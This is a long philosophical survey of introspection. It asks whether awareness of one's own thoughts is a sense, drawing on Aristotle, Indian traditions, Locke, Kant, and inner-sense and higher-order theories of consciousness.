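# Introspection: whether awareness of one's own thoughts is a sense, and what it can and cannot reveal

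## What introspection is

Introspection is the process by which people form judgments about their own current or very recent mental states, such as what they are thinking, feeling, seeing or wanting. Many philosophers have treated the knowledge it yields as the most secure anyone has, and some have tried to build the rest of knowledge on it. Psychologists depend on it whenever they ask people to describe a mental image, rate a pain or state an opinion. There is still no agreed account of how it works, and *The Routledge Handbook of Introspection* (Giustina, 2026) gives separate chapters to five families of theory.

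A woman washing the dishes notices that she has spent the past minute silently rehearsing a conversation with her landlord about the boiler. She did not learn this by watching her own behaviour, because her hands were in the sink and her lips were still. Nobody told her, either. A friend standing beside her might have guessed that she had something on her mind, but would have had to ask what it was.

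Behaviourists have trouble explaining cases like this one, because they held that people know their own mental states only by observing their own behaviour or by relying on others who have observed it. An encyclopedia entry titled *Self-Knowledge* repeats an old joke about them, in which one behaviourist greets another in the street with "You feel fine! How do I feel?"

In *A Simple Theory of Introspection*, Smithies recommends treating the word "introspection" as a placeholder for the distinctive way in which people know their own minds, whatever that turns out to be. The word comes from the Latin for looking into, which suggests that the woman looked inward and found the rehearsal there. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought something similar and wrote of an "internal Sense". But the word's origin doesn't show that introspection works like looking.

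### Six conditions, three of them disputed

Introspection can't be defined just as learning about one's own present state of mind, since people can do that in many ways nobody would call introspection. Byrne lists a few in *Introspection and Evidence*. Someone can learn that she is angry from a friend, from a "cerebroscope" (an imaginary instrument that displays mental states), or by remembering that she went to bed angry and knowing that her anger always lasts until morning.

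The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) sets out three conditions that few contemporary philosophers of mind would drop. First, the process must aim at judgments about the mind, and not, at least directly, about anything outside it. Second, it must concern only one's own mind, so a method that works equally well on other people is not introspective. Philosophers disagree about how to describe cases that would challenge this condition, such as telepathy or two brains wired together. Third, the mental state must be current or only just past. A man who remembers thinking about Montaigne on yesterday's walk can introspect the vivid memory he is having now, but not the original thought. Everyday speech is looser on this point, and people will call it introspection when they brood over why they ended a relationship a month ago.

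The woman at the sink meets all three conditions. Three further conditions are harder to apply to her, and philosophers disagree about whether they belong in the definition.

One is directness. Suppose a driver sees a car twenty feet ahead and reasons that, since the car is there and her eyes are open, she must be having a visual experience of a car. Her conclusion is about her own present mind, but she inferred it partly from a fact about the road, and many philosophers would not call that introspection. Directness is hard to define exactly, and the usual explanations rely on examples like this.

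Another condition is detection, which requires that the mental state already exist and that it cause the judgment. Judgments that make themselves true don't meet this condition. If someone silently says to herself, "I am now saying the word 'applesauce' to myself", she is right, she knows that she is right, and nobody else could know it in the same way. But she produced what she was reporting in the act of reporting it, so there was no earlier state for her to detect.

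The last condition is effort. People are not introspecting every minute of the day, so on this view introspection takes a special act of reflection that interrupts the ordinary flow of thought. This excludes the constant background monitoring that one part of the brain may do of another. The dishwashing case is less clear. The woman did not set out to examine her thoughts, so whether her noticing counts as introspection depends on whether "effort" means trying or only a break in the flow of thought.

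Writers differ on how broadly to define introspection, which is partly a matter of choice. *Introspective Insecurity* defines it as an unmediated judgment about one's own current psychological state, so a person who infers from neural or behavioural evidence that she is in pain has not introspected. Byrne's definition is broader than almost anyone's. He would still call it introspection if people turned out to learn about themselves by the same unaided observation they use on their neighbours, so he does not even require that the method work only on oneself.

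The most useful definition lies between these. Introspection is whatever first-person process yields judgments about one's own current or very recent mental states. Whether that process is direct, involves detection or takes effort then has to be argued for. Defining introspection as a form of detection would settle one of the main disputes by stipulation.

### What it might reveal

The rehearsed conversation contains several things that the woman might try to report, and they are quite different from one another.

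Philosophers most often take experiences and attitudes to be the two classes of mental state open to introspection. An experience is a conscious state that there is something it is like to have, and the standard examples are pains, visual impressions and mental images. When a woman thinks in inner speech about phoning her landlord, the speech, which has something of the sound of a voice, is an experience, and so is any tightness that comes with it. An attitude is a state directed at a content, such as her belief that the landlord will make excuses or her intention to phone him on Monday. Many attitudes persist when nothing is going on in consciousness, as her intention did while she was asleep last night. The two classes may overlap, and it does not follow that every member of either is open to introspection. Many philosophers accept that some beliefs and desires are unconscious in roughly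 Freud's sense.

She might also try to say why the landlord came to mind just then, or why she settled on Monday. People readily answer such questions about causes, but psychologists have found the answers unreliable, and they commonly describe the errors as failures of introspection. Many philosophers reply that introspection could never reach the causes of a choice, so the errors come from guesswork. The disagreement is partly verbal, but someone who counts causes as targets of introspection will rate it as much less accurate than someone who leaves them out.

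Finally, there are processes that nobody thinks we can introspect. In the early stages of vision, the brain works out edges and surfaces from the light reaching the eye. When we hear speech, it sorts a stream of sound into the consonants and vowels of a language. Both processes are mental in some important sense, but we cannot become aware of either by paying attention. A person may reflect on whether she is generous, but philosophers generally doubt that she can introspect her generosity, or any other character trait, the way she can introspect an itch.

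Introspection may not use the same process for all the remaining targets. Some accounts start from attitudes and others from experiences, and it is not always clear whether an account of one is meant to apply to the other.

### Sensing the body, and monitoring one's own thinking

Introspection can be confused with sensing one's own body. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, contrasts it with interoception, which concerns the state of the organs, and proprioception, which concerns posture. All three give a person information about herself that others do not get in the same way, but interoception and proprioception are about the body. A woman with her eyes shut can judge that her arms are crossed, which a bystander can check by looking. She can also judge that she feels as though her arms were crossed. This second judgment is about her mind, and it could be true even if her arms were at her sides.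 The same distinction applies to pain. "My toe is being pinched" is about the toe, while "I have a pain that seems to be in my toe" is about an experience.

The other is metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises the standard description, by the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens. Ordinary thinking happens at an "object level". A "meta level" holds a model of that thinking, receives feedback from it (monitoring) and sends back commands that change it (control). A student monitors her thinking when she notices that she hasn't understood a paragraph, and controls it when she decides to reread the paragraph.

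She may have done both without forming any judgment about her own mind. Proust (2019) defines metacognition as a set of abilities for controlling and monitoring one's own cognitive activity. Under this definition, young children and monkeys can have metacognition even if they lack the concept of a belief or a memory. For Sackur, introspection is the explicit part of metacognitive monitoring, the part whose results the subject can express. The expression need not be verbal, since a well-designed task can let a monkey communicate whether it has the impression of seeing something.

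So much of metacognition is not introspection, either because it controls thinking or because its results never lead to a report. Whether all introspection is metacognition is less clear. Noticing that one's neck itches is plainly introspection, but it is a stretch to call the itch a cognitive process under supervision. For interpreting experiments, it matters more that metacognition can occur without introspection, because an animal or a person may regulate their own thinking very well and have little to report about it.

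### Privileged access, infallibility and self-intimation

The woman at the sink seems to be an authority on what she was rehearsing. Philosophers have meant several different things by this kind of authority, and the differences matter for nearly every later argument.

Privileged access is having a way of knowing one's own mind that others lack, or knowing it better than they do. An itch is the usual example. A man knows that his neck itches without inspecting the insect bite or watching himself scratch, whereas his wife has to rely on the bite, the scratching or his word. In his part of *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011), Byrne calls having a special way of knowing "peculiar" access, reserves "privileged" access for knowing better, and points out that neither entails the other.

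Infallibility and self-intimation are much stronger, and they run in opposite directions. For a given mental state:

- A self-ascription is infallible if, necessarily, whenever I judge that I am in the state, I am in it.
- The state is self-intimating if, necessarily, whenever I am in the state, I am aware, or judge, that I am in it.

A judgment about one's own mind is infallible if it cannot be wrong, and a mental state is self-intimating if nobody can be in it without knowing. The judgment "I am thinking" is infallible, because making a judgment is a kind of thinking. An undisputed example of self-intimation is harder to find. Severe pain is the most popular candidate, on the ground that nobody could be in agony without knowing it. Milder pains look less promising. Smithies describes a footballer who is hurt during a match and does not notice the pain until it ends.

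The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* notes that infallibility and self-intimation can each occur without the other. "I am thinking" is true whenever anyone judges it, so the judgment is infallible, but people think for hours without judging that they are thinking, so the state is not self-intimating. Conversely, even if people always knew when they were in pain, they might still sometimes judge that they were in pain when they were not. Smithies describes an initiation trick in which the victim, threatened with a red-hot poker, feels an ice cube against his skin and mistakes the cold for pain.

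A person can have privileged access to her own thoughts without being infallible about them or noticing all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops a comparison, from the philosopher Crispin Wright, with a person whose turn it is to look into a kaleidoscope. She is the best person in the room to ask which colour dominates, but she may be colour-blind without knowing it, and she may overlook a fragment at the edge.

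Infallibility and self-intimation can also hold without privilege, though this is less obvious. In *Varieties of Privileged Access*, Alston (1971) defines privilege so that a person has it only if her position is favourable in a way that no one else's is. Suppose two people's brains were wired together so that neither could be unaware of, or wrong about, any pain that either of them had. Each would be infallible about her own pains, and those pains would be self-intimating, but she would have no advantage over her partner.

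Alston also distinguishes two weaker notions that are often given the same names. He calls a belief indubitable if nobody could have grounds for doubting it, and incorrigible if nobody else could show it to be mistaken. An incorrigible belief might still be false. Older writers often say "incorrigible" when they mean infallible, which makes some of the classic discussions confusing.

Hardly anyone now claims infallibility or self-intimation for the whole of the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives a simple counterexample to both. Kate's therapist wrongly tells her that she distrusts her mother, and she believes him. She therefore holds a false belief about her own attitude and is also unaware that she trusts her mother. A defender of infallibility can reply that Kate relied on testimony, and that the claim covers only judgments reached by introspection.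 That reply does not work for Alston's example of an overprotective mother, who keeps her daughter at home for fear of a rival but sincerely says, without anyone having told her so, that she wants only to protect the girl from harm. Alston thinks the strong claims do better with sensations and passing thoughts, though he does not regard them as safe even there, because judging that a feeling is a pain means applying a general concept to it, and concepts can be misapplied.

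### Two questions

Two questions recur in the study of introspection. The first is whether people have a dedicated process for detecting their own mental states, separate from how they learn about everything else. The second is how accurately they report those states.

Whether people have special access to their own minds is a separate question from whether they are reliable about them. Byrne imagines a clairvoyant to whom the winners of horse races simply occur. This faculty is special and uses no evidence, but the clairvoyant may still be wrong about most races. People's access to their own minds could likewise be special but unreliable, so evidence that they are often wrong would not show that they lack special access.

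People can also be right about their own thoughts without a special channel for detecting them. The thought "I am thinking" is true whenever someone has it, and no inner detector is needed to explain why. A person could also learn about herself exactly as she learns about others, by noticing what she says and does and drawing conclusions. Because she is always present, she would have far more evidence in her own case, and she might know herself better than anyone else does.

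The questions are related. If people turn out to know their own minds much better than other people's, a reasonable suggestion in Byrne and Boyle is that the special method presumably explains the difference. But this has to be shown separately for each kind of target. The woman at the sink might have a dedicated and dependable way of detecting her own inner speech, but only be able to guess why she was thinking about her landlord.

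## What makes something a sense, and whether awareness of thought qualifies

Even if the woman at the sink has a dedicated way of detecting her own inner speech, it is hard to say whether that would be a sense, because philosophers disagree about what makes even sight or hearing a sense. O'Callaghan (2021) writes that there is still no satisfactory account of this.

Part of the difficulty is that people confuse two questions, which Matthen separates in *The Individuation of the Senses*. The first is what makes seeing different from hearing. The second is what distinguishes the senses as a group from everything else in the body that gathers information. Philosophers devised the best-known criteria to answer the first question, but the dispute about introspection depends on the second. The criteria still help, but applying them to thought extends them beyond their original purpose.

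### How philosophers tell the senses apart

In 1962 the philosopher H. P. Grice listed four features that might distinguish one sense from another:

- the properties that the sense detects, such as colour for sight or flavour for taste
- the character of the experience, meaning what seeing is like as opposed to hearing
- the kind of physical stimulus, such as light or pressure waves in the air
- the organ, such as the eye or the ear, and its connections to the brain

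Gray (2012), in *On the Nature of the Senses*, says it is unclear whether Grice was describing how people distinguish the senses or recommending a way to do it. This makes little difference for the five familiar senses, since all four features divide them in roughly the same way. The features are harder to apply to other animals. A bat, for example, sends out high-pitched cries and uses the echoes to find the size, shape and position of objects in the dark. The stimulus is sound and the organ is an ear, which suggests hearing. But the bat detects solid objects at a distance, which people do by sight, and nobody knows quite what its experience is like.

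Brian Keeley proposed criteria that biologists can apply without knowing what an animal's experience is like. On his view, an animal has a particular sense if it has an organ connected to its nervous system, the organ responds to some physical energy, the animal can use it to discriminate between things in its behaviour, and the system evolved or developed for that purpose. He drops Grice's appeals to the properties detected and to the character of the experience. Fulkerson, in *What Counts as Touch?*, thinks this makes the view especially useful for assessing other species. Keeley's favourite example, which he revisits in *Nonhuman Animal Senses* (2013), is the star-nosed mole. Biologists had suggested that its fleshy nose detected electricity or chemicals, until Ken Catania's work showed that it is an organ of touch.

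The condition about evolved function rules out some accidental sensitivities. You feel something if you touch a nine-volt battery to your tongue, but Matthen, following Keeley, denies that this gives you an electrical sense. The sensation feels like a touch or sometimes a flavour, and natural selection has not given humans any system for extracting information about electricity from it. Sharks do have such a system, and they find prey by detecting how it disturbs the surrounding electric field.

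Macpherson (2010), in *Taxonomising the senses*, argues that we need not choose between Grice's four criteria and can treat them as dimensions of a space in which every actual or possible sense has a position. Human vision lies fairly close to the vision of bees, which can detect ultraviolet light, and further from the echolocation of bats. Her hardest case is a device for blind people in which a camera controls a grid of pins that vibrate against the skin. Users feel the pins at first, but with practice they begin to perceive objects in front of them. Macpherson describes this as partly like sight, partly like touch and partly like neither, and she thinks that once we have recorded these similarities, there is no further question about which sense it is. In later work she says that the senses differ in degree and are not natural kinds.

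If she is right, there may be no sharp answer to whether awareness of thought is a sense. Her view leaves room for such a sense, since she takes the many extra senses in fiction, including mind-reading, as a sign that the everyday concept does not fix the number of senses. But her space arranges senses without giving a rule for deciding what counts as one. She lists being at least partly directed at the outside world among the features that people have required of a sense, and that requirement would exclude awareness of thought by definition.

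### Sight, the body and thought compared

Interoception, the sensing of the state of the body's organs, is a good comparison for awareness of thought because both are directed inward. The table applies Grice's and Keeley's criteria to interoception, sight and awareness of thought.

| Criterion | Sight | Interoception | Awareness of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties detected (Grice) | Met. Only sight detects colour. | Largely met. Thirst and a full bladder concern bodily conditions that the five senses do not detect. | Met, if anything is detected. No other sense picks up what one is thinking, but this assumes that the thought came first and caused the judgment. |
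| Character of the experience (Grice) | Met. Seeing red has a quality that one could hardly convey to a blind person. | Partly met. Thirst has a distinctive feel, but the monitoring of carbon dioxide in the blood has none. | Apparently not met. Noticing a thought seems to add no feel to that of the thought itself. |
| Physical stimulus (Grice and Keeley) | Met. Light strikes the retina. | Met. Receptors respond to chemical and mechanical changes in the body. | Doubtful. The cause would be activity already in the brain. |
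| Organ (Grice and Keeley) | Met. The eyes connect to the visual cortex. | Partly met. There are many scattered receptors wired to the brain, but no single organ. | Met only if a mechanism inside the brain counts as an organ. |
| Discriminating behaviour (Keeley) | Met. Sighted animals steer around obstacles. | Met. Thirsty animals look for water. | Met in reports. People can say whether they were planning or daydreaming, though they might manage this without a sense. |
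| Evolved function (Keeley) | Met. | Met. It helps to keep the body's condition within limits. | Unknown. It might have evolved for monitoring one's own thinking, or be a by-product of mindreading, the ordinary ability to work out what mental states someone is in. |

Interoception shows that a sense need not be directed at the outside world. Keeley thinks of a sense as a route by which information enters the central nervous system from outside it. Information from the stomach meets this condition because the stomach is outside that system. Thoughts are presumably inside it, so awareness of them fails Keeley's test by definition, however well the mechanism behind it works.

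Some systems monitor the body without being senses. Receptors track carbon dioxide in the blood and adjust breathing to match, but Matthen points out that nobody experiences the carbon dioxide level directly. A person can work it out only by noticing that she is breathing harder and knowing why people do that. He also thinks such monitors contribute little or nothing to learning. In one of his examples, Suzy usually makes coffee while preparing breakfast, and her stomach comes to growl at the smell of coffee even on days when she skips the meal. Barbara does her yoga in a hot room, where it raises her blood pressure and makes her sweat. When she demonstrates an exercise in the cold, her blood pressure still rises but she doesn't sweat, because her body has not learned to treat the rise as a sign of heat. Matthen admits that there is some evidence of weak learning from such monitors, so the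 difference may be one of degree.

He builds a two-part definition from cases like these. First, a sense must start from transducers, cells that turn physical energy into nerve signals, and must process those signals in a way dedicated to extracting information from them. Second, its output must combine with that of the other senses in guiding belief, action and learning. Thirst has a good claim to be a sense under this definition because it has its own receptors and processing in the brain.

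Awareness of thought meets the requirement about output. The woman who notices that she is rehearsing an argument can take it as a sign that she is worried, or decide to stop and listen to the radio. But awareness of thought has no transducers. Matthen discusses a close parallel, the "number sense" by which people and other primates estimate the size of small collections. It works on both flashes and sounds, and no cell in the body responds to number as such. It uses what the senses have already delivered, so he classifies it as a module that operates after perception. A mechanism for detecting thoughts would likewise start from states that are already mental.

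This is probably the best reason for refusing to call awareness of thought a sense, but it is compatible with most of inner sense theory. That theory holds that a dedicated, perception-like process detects one's own mental states, which exist independently of being detected. A module that took in thoughts and produced judgments about them could do nearly everything the theory requires, whether or not it counted as a sense.

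### The missing organ and the missing appearance

The most obvious difference between introspection and sight is that introspection has no visible organ. People can shut their eyes or hold their noses, but they have nothing to shut when they want to stop noticing their thoughts.

The history of the sense of balance suggests some caution here. People had known about vertigo since antiquity, but according to Keeley, the organ of balance had still not been identified in the nineteenth century. Anatomists knew about the semicircular canals of the inner ear but thought they were part of hearing. In the 1820s, the physiologist Flourens found that damaging the canals in pigeons and rabbits disrupted their movements, which he attributed to painful noises. Ernst Mach later studied balance in people using a specially built spinning chair. He most admired an experiment by Alois Kreidl on crustaceans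 that use grains of sand in their balance organs and replace the grains when they moult. Kreidl gave them iron filings instead, and when he held a magnet nearby, the animals tilted as though the direction of gravity had changed.

So a sense can exist for a long time before anyone finds its organ. But balance had a distinctive experience to explain and a structure in the ear with no settled function, and introspection has neither. A defender of inner sense can look for the organ inside the brain, as David Armstrong did when he described introspection as a self-scanning process there. Macpherson allows that a sense organ may include the nerves and cortical regions that serve it, so this extension of the word is not absurd. It does make organs easy to find, however, since the number sense must also depend on some part of the brain. We would beg the question if we required receptors outside the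 brain, which rules out inner sense from the start, or if we accepted any brain mechanism, which lets it in automatically.

Introspection also seems to lack an appearance of its own. Smelling a banana has a distinctive quality, but someone who then attends to the fact that she is smelling it doesn't find a second quality through which the smelling appears to her. If introspection were like the other senses, there would be an appearance of the banana and also an appearance of that appearance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters and critics of inner sense have mostly agreed that this second layer does not exist, though Uriah Kriegel may be an exception. Sydney Shoemaker made its absence one of several objections to inner sense. Whether thinking has a felt character is a separate dispute, because that character would belong to the thought and not to the awareness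 of it.

How much the missing appearance matters depends on whether every sense must produce experiences. In many animals, an organ in the nose detects pheromones, the chemical signals that pass between members of a species. Macpherson thinks this system is a good candidate for a sense in humans, although it produces no experience. Matthen notes that scientists dispute whether it works in humans. Bees also have senses, and they may not be conscious. A critic who argues that awareness of thought is not a sense because it lacks an appearance must therefore assume that every sense produces experiences, which Keeley's criteria reject and which is doubtful for other reasons.

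Grice's appeal to the character of experience is also awkward because people have to introspect to apply it. Psychologists once argued about whether the pain of a burn is an intense sensation of heat or a separate sensation that comes with the heat, and Matthen remarks that introspection could not settle the question. So we should be a little careful with the finding that introspection has no feel of its own.

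Defining a sense by the properties it detects gives the most support to the idea of an inner sense, but this criterion is too broad. Only memory gives a person access to the events of her own past, but few people would call memory a sense for that reason. Saying that introspection *detects* thoughts also assumes the main point in dispute.

### Aristotle's regress

The oldest argument on the subject concerns perception and not thought. In Book III, chapter 2, Aristotle, in *De Anima (On the soul)*, starts from the fact that we perceive that we are seeing, and asks what we perceive it with. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

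1. We must perceive that we see either by sight or by some other sense.
2. If we used another sense, it would have to perceive both the seeing and the colour seen, so two senses would have colour as their object.
3. Something would also have to perceive this other sense at work, and something else would have to perceive *that*, and so on for ever, unless at some point a sense perceives itself.
4. If a sense can perceive itself, we might as well say so of sight to begin with.

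Aristotle sees a difficulty with the idea that we perceive our seeing by sight. If what we see must have colour, then our seeing would have to be coloured. He replies that perceiving by sight is more than seeing colours, because we also use sight to tell that it is dark. He also replies that what sees does, in a sense, become coloured, because the eye takes on the colour of the object without its matter.

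The regress needs a further premise, that we perceive every one of our perceptions. Without it, the series could stop at a perception that nobody perceives. In *Aristotle on Consciousness*, Caston (2002) finds Aristotle relying on this premise elsewhere, in his reply to earlier thinkers who held that the eye is made of fire because people see a flash when they rub their eyes in the dark. Aristotle objects that the eye would then see itself all the time, and that nobody can see something without being aware of it. As Caston reads him, a single act of perceiving is directed both at the colour and at itself. A modern inner sense theorist will reject the premise and let the series end in a state the person is unaware of. Caston counts this as a drawback because it means that mental states need not be conscious, but anyone who already believes in unconscious mental states will readily accept that.

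Aristotle may not have been talking about awareness of mental states at all. Trubowitz (2025), in *Aristotle on Perceptual Self-Consciousness*, argues that "sight" in this passage means the eye, and that "seeing" means the eye's taking on a colour. The eye can do this without our noticing, as when someone deep in thought misses what is right in front of her. On this reading, to perceive that we see is to tell, by using our eyes, that a coloured object is there. Another complication is that in *On Sleep* Aristotle denies that we perceive our seeing by sight, and attributes this perception to a part common to all the sense organs.

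Whichever reading is right, Aristotle was not proposing a sixth sense, because he ties senses closely to organs. He argues that anyone who lacks a sense must lack an organ. Since organs consist of air or water, and normal animals already have both sorts, no sense is missing. He also argues that the mind has no organ, because it can think about anything and a bodily nature would interfere with this. By his standards, whatever makes us aware of our thoughts is not a sense, and modern criteria that require an organ also exclude it.

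### Mind as a sixth sense in India

The Abhidharma, a body of Buddhist theory that divides experience into its elements, counts the mind as a sense faculty, along with the eye, ear, nose, tongue and body. Each faculty has its own objects. The eye has visible forms, the ear has sounds, and the mind has *dharmas*, a broad class that includes feelings and other mental states.

A faculty in this scheme is something on which a type of consciousness depends. Visual consciousness arises when an eye and a visible form come together, and mental consciousness also needs a basis. Vasubandhu, who wrote the *Treasury of Abhidharma* in the fourth or fifth century CE, identified the mind faculty with the moment of consciousness that has just passed. He said the purpose was to give mental consciousness a support like that of the other five kinds. Theravāda commentators looked for a physical support and chose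 the heart.

The Buddhist mind faculty has its own objects, as Grice would want, but for Vasubandhu it has no bodily organ, and nothing in the scheme corresponds to a physical stimulus. Introspection is also not its main function, because its objects include concepts, nirvana and whatever the other five faculties have perceived, as well as mental states.

Buddhists also disagreed about whether a mental state can be aware of itself. One school said it cannot, just as a fingertip cannot touch itself, and held that a later moment of consciousness is aware of an earlier one. Dignāga, writing around 500 CE, replied that if each mental state needed another to make us aware of it, the series would never end, so a mental state must be aware of itself. His argument is very close to Aristotle's and depends on much the same premise.

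The Nyāya school, a Hindu tradition devoted to logic and the theory of knowledge, came nearer to a full inner sense theory. Its founding text, the *Nyāya-sūtra*, argues for an inner instrument called *manas* on the grounds that cognitions do not occur simultaneously. A person's eyes, nose and skin can all be in contact with their objects at once, and the self is available to all of them, yet she has only one cognition at a time. The text infers that every sense needs a further instrument, which can serve only one sense at a time. Nyāya philosophers concluded that this instrument is as small as an atom and moves very fast. They answered the objection that we often seem to perceive several things together by arguing that quick succession can look simultaneous, just as a whirling torch looks like a ring of fire.

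Nyāya philosophers had another argument that bears more directly on introspection. They held that perception always requires an instrument. We are aware of our own pleasures, pains and desires, but no outer sense can perceive them, so there must be an inner sense, *manas*. A person also uses *manas* to become aware that she has just seen a pot. This second cognition can itself go unnoticed, so the Nyāya account avoids an infinite regress of cognitions.

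They found it difficult to call *manas* a sense. The *Nyāya-sūtra* lists only the five outer senses. The commentator Vātsyāyana explained that *manas* was left out because it is so unlike the others, which are made of physical elements and are each limited to one type of object. He added that other thinkers counted it as a sense, and that a view counts as accepted if the text does not reject it. Dignāga objected that, by this reasoning, the other five need not have been listed either.

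*Manas* has the best claim of the historical proposals to meet Grice's criteria. It has proper objects, it works by contact, and it is an organ of a sort. But Nyāya philosophers inferred its existence and never located it in the body. The argument from single cognitions supports a limit on attention at least as well as an extra organ, and the argument from pleasure and pain assumes that awareness of them needs an instrument.

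### Locke and Kant

In Europe the phrase "inner sense" is much older than Locke. Caston traces it at least to Augustine, who held that an inner sense lets both people and animals perceive that they are perceiving. Medieval writers typically counted five inner senses and assigned each to a part of the brain, which served as its organ. But perceiving that one perceives was only one function of one of these senses, and they usually attributed awareness of *thinking* to reason. Some late Greek commentators had earlier described an attentive part of the soul that says "I thought" or "I was angry". They assigned it to the rational soul and denied that it was a sense.

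Locke extended the idea to all of mental life. He usually called the faculty "reflection" and held that it gives us our ideas of perceiving, doubting, believing, reasoning and willing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his admission that it is "not Sense, as having nothing to do with external Objects", but he thought it similar enough to a sense to be called one. The similarity is that, for Locke, all our ideas come from experience, and reflection supplies those of mental operations much as the eyes supply those of colours. He proposed no organ or physical stimulus for it, so it meets Grice's criterion about the properties detected but little else.

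Locke also thought that nobody can think without perceiving that he thinks, which brings back Aristotle's regress. Leibniz argued in his reply to Locke that if we had to reflect on every thought, we would also have to reflect on each reflection, and we would never get to a new thought.

Kant had a different reason for calling inner sense a sense. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, to have a sense is to be affected by something and so to receive a representation of it. Outer sense presents things in space, while inner sense presents what Caston translates as "one's self and one's inner condition" in time. Because we are passive in both, we know ourselves and outer objects only as they appear to us. Kant therefore claimed less for introspection than Locke had, since inner sense gives no special insight into what the mind is in itself. He distinguished inner sense from "apperception", the bare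 awareness that it is I who think, and complained that psychologists confused the two. He did not count apperception as a sense because it is something the mind does, not something it receives.

Being affected is a much weaker requirement than any on Grice's or Keeley's list. Kant knew that inner sense had no organ in the usual meaning of the word. In his *Anthropology* he wrote that there is only one inner sense, because people do not have different organs for sensing themselves inwardly, and that one could call the soul its organ.

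## Theories that the mind detects its own states

Kant could name no organ of inner sense except the soul. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed in 1968 that the brain scans itself, and later detection theories are mostly attempts to fill in the details. It helps to compare them on what goes into the process, what happens in it, what comes out, and what would count as a mistake.

### Armstrong's self-scanning brain

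Suppose a man has a pain in his back. Armstrong, a materialist, took the pain to be a state of the man's brain. In his view, a further process in the brain responds to that state by producing an awareness of it, much as an alarm responds to smoke by making a noise.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Armstrong treats the brain's scan of itself as quick, simple and more or less continuous, with little interference from the rest of a person's thinking. So a person's brain may be scanning itself while they read the newspaper, without their trying to reflect on anything.

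Armstrong's most important premise was that a pain and the awareness of it are distinct. As *Introspection and Distinctness* recounts, he used it both to defend self-scanning and to attack the idea that introspection is infallible. If the pain merely causes the awareness, then either could occur without the other. The scanner might misfire and make someone judge falsely that he is in pain, so introspection would be fallible. It might also miss a pain, so that he has one without knowing it, and pains would not be self-intimating.

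Armstrong argues only that mistakes are possible, not that they are common. A good smoke alarm can go for years without a false alarm. His argument depends entirely on the premise, which Sydney Shoemaker rejected.

Armstrong argued separately that some such process must exist. Someone who adds up a bill in her head has to keep track of how far she has got, or she won't know what to do next. He concluded that people must have a way of becoming aware of their current mental states. The example shows that thinking needs feedback, but it shows less clearly that thinking needs awareness, since metacognition can occur without introspection.

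### Lycan and the conscious percept

Philosophers have also used inner scanning to explain what makes a mental state conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes Armstrong's example of a driver who "comes to" after several miles on automatic pilot. The driver remembers nothing of the road, but he must have seen it, since he didn't crash. Armstrong proposes that the driver saw the road without being aware of seeing it.

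William Lycan built a theory of consciousness on this idea. *Monitoring consciousness*, a University of Hong Kong course page, quotes his definition of consciousness as "the functioning of internal attention mechanisms" directed at lower-order mental states. A lower-order (or first-order) state concerns the world or the body, and a higher-order state concerns another mental state. The attention mechanisms relay and coordinate information about what is going on in the mind.

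When a woman looks at a red rose, her visual system produces a percept that represents red. This percept could guide her hand without being conscious. If an internal attention mechanism detects the percept, the mechanism produces a second representation, whose content is roughly "experience of red". The percept then becomes conscious, although the second representation does not.

The theory neatly explains blindsight, a condition in which damage to the primary visual cortex leaves people apparently blind in part of their visual field. When asked to guess whether that part contains an X or an O, they do remarkably well. On an inner-sense account, they have a percept of the letter, but their inner sense does not scan it.

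Lycan's theory depends on the principle that a conscious state is one its subject is aware of being in. Weisberg (2020), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, argues that this principle is part of common sense, because we would hardly call a state conscious if the person was not aware of it. He adds that the awareness must seem direct. If a man believes he is angry only because a friend told him so, his anger can remain unconscious.

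Blindsight and absent-minded driving can be explained without an inner scanner. A first-order theorist, who thinks a mental state can be conscious without the person being aware of that state, can say that a percept is conscious when it is available to belief and thought, and unconscious when it only guides movement. The driver may also have been conscious of the road all along but immediately forgotten it.

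### Does the scan have a quality of its own?

Lycan argued that the higher-order state resembles a perception rather than a thought, because people can be aware of many more features of their experience than they have concepts for. For example, a woman can notice a difference between two shades of red without having a concept of either shade. Lycan inferred that the monitor represents experience without concepts, and he thought perception represents the world in the same way.

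David Rosenthal, whose rival theory makes the higher-order state a thought, replied that this underestimates our concepts. Comparative concepts such as "lighter than" let a person distinguish a huge number of shades that she could not name. Charles Siewert argued in *Consciousness Neglect and Inner Sense* (2001) that nobody had explained nonconceptual higher-order representations well enough to justify attributing them to ourselves.

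Rosenthal also objected to comparing introspection with perception. He argued that if people perceived their own experiences, the perceiving should have sensory qualities of its own. Introspection has no such qualities, so he concluded that the higher-order state is a thought.

Lycan concedes the difference but denies that inner sense has to resemble the outer senses in every way. An inner-sense theorist can also explain the difference. On this theory, a state has a conscious feel only if something scans it. The scan of the rose experience is not normally scanned itself, so we should not expect it to have a feel. This answer is fair, but it gives us no positive reason to call the scan a perception.

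Rosenthal (2026) presses that point in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, saying that inner perception may be little more than a metaphor without a sense modality for it. Finding something in the brain that works like an inner sense would not satisfy him, because he wants a psychological explanation of consciousness. But he also thinks Armstrong's version is often very close to his own, since Armstrong took perceiving itself to be a matter of applying concepts. Weisberg likewise suspects that inner perception and inner thought may not differ much.

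Both theories have to explain why awareness of a mental state should make it conscious, since a rock doesn't become conscious when I become aware of it. Lycan and Rosenthal answer that mental states are different by nature, but Weisberg thinks this answer is incomplete. He adds that the higher-order state represents me as *being in* the state, and it is unclear how I could be aware of myself as being in a rock state. Liver states are a harder case, because someone with jaundice can think "I am metabolising bilirubin slowly". Weisberg answers that the human brain is not built for liver states to trigger this awareness spontaneously, as mental states do.

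### A scan with nothing to scan

If the scan and its target are distinct, the scan can go wrong. Weisberg compares three cases in which a woman's higher-order state represents her as seeing red. In the first she is seeing red, in the second she is seeing green, and in the third she is in no visual state at all.

The last two cases are just mistakes in a theory of introspection, but they are a much bigger problem for a theory of consciousness. If the higher-order state determines what the experience is like for her, all three cases should feel the same. In the last one, she would have an experience exactly like seeing red, with no visual state for the scan to make conscious. The theory starts from the claim that a conscious state is a state she is aware of, but here the state she seems to be aware of does not exist.

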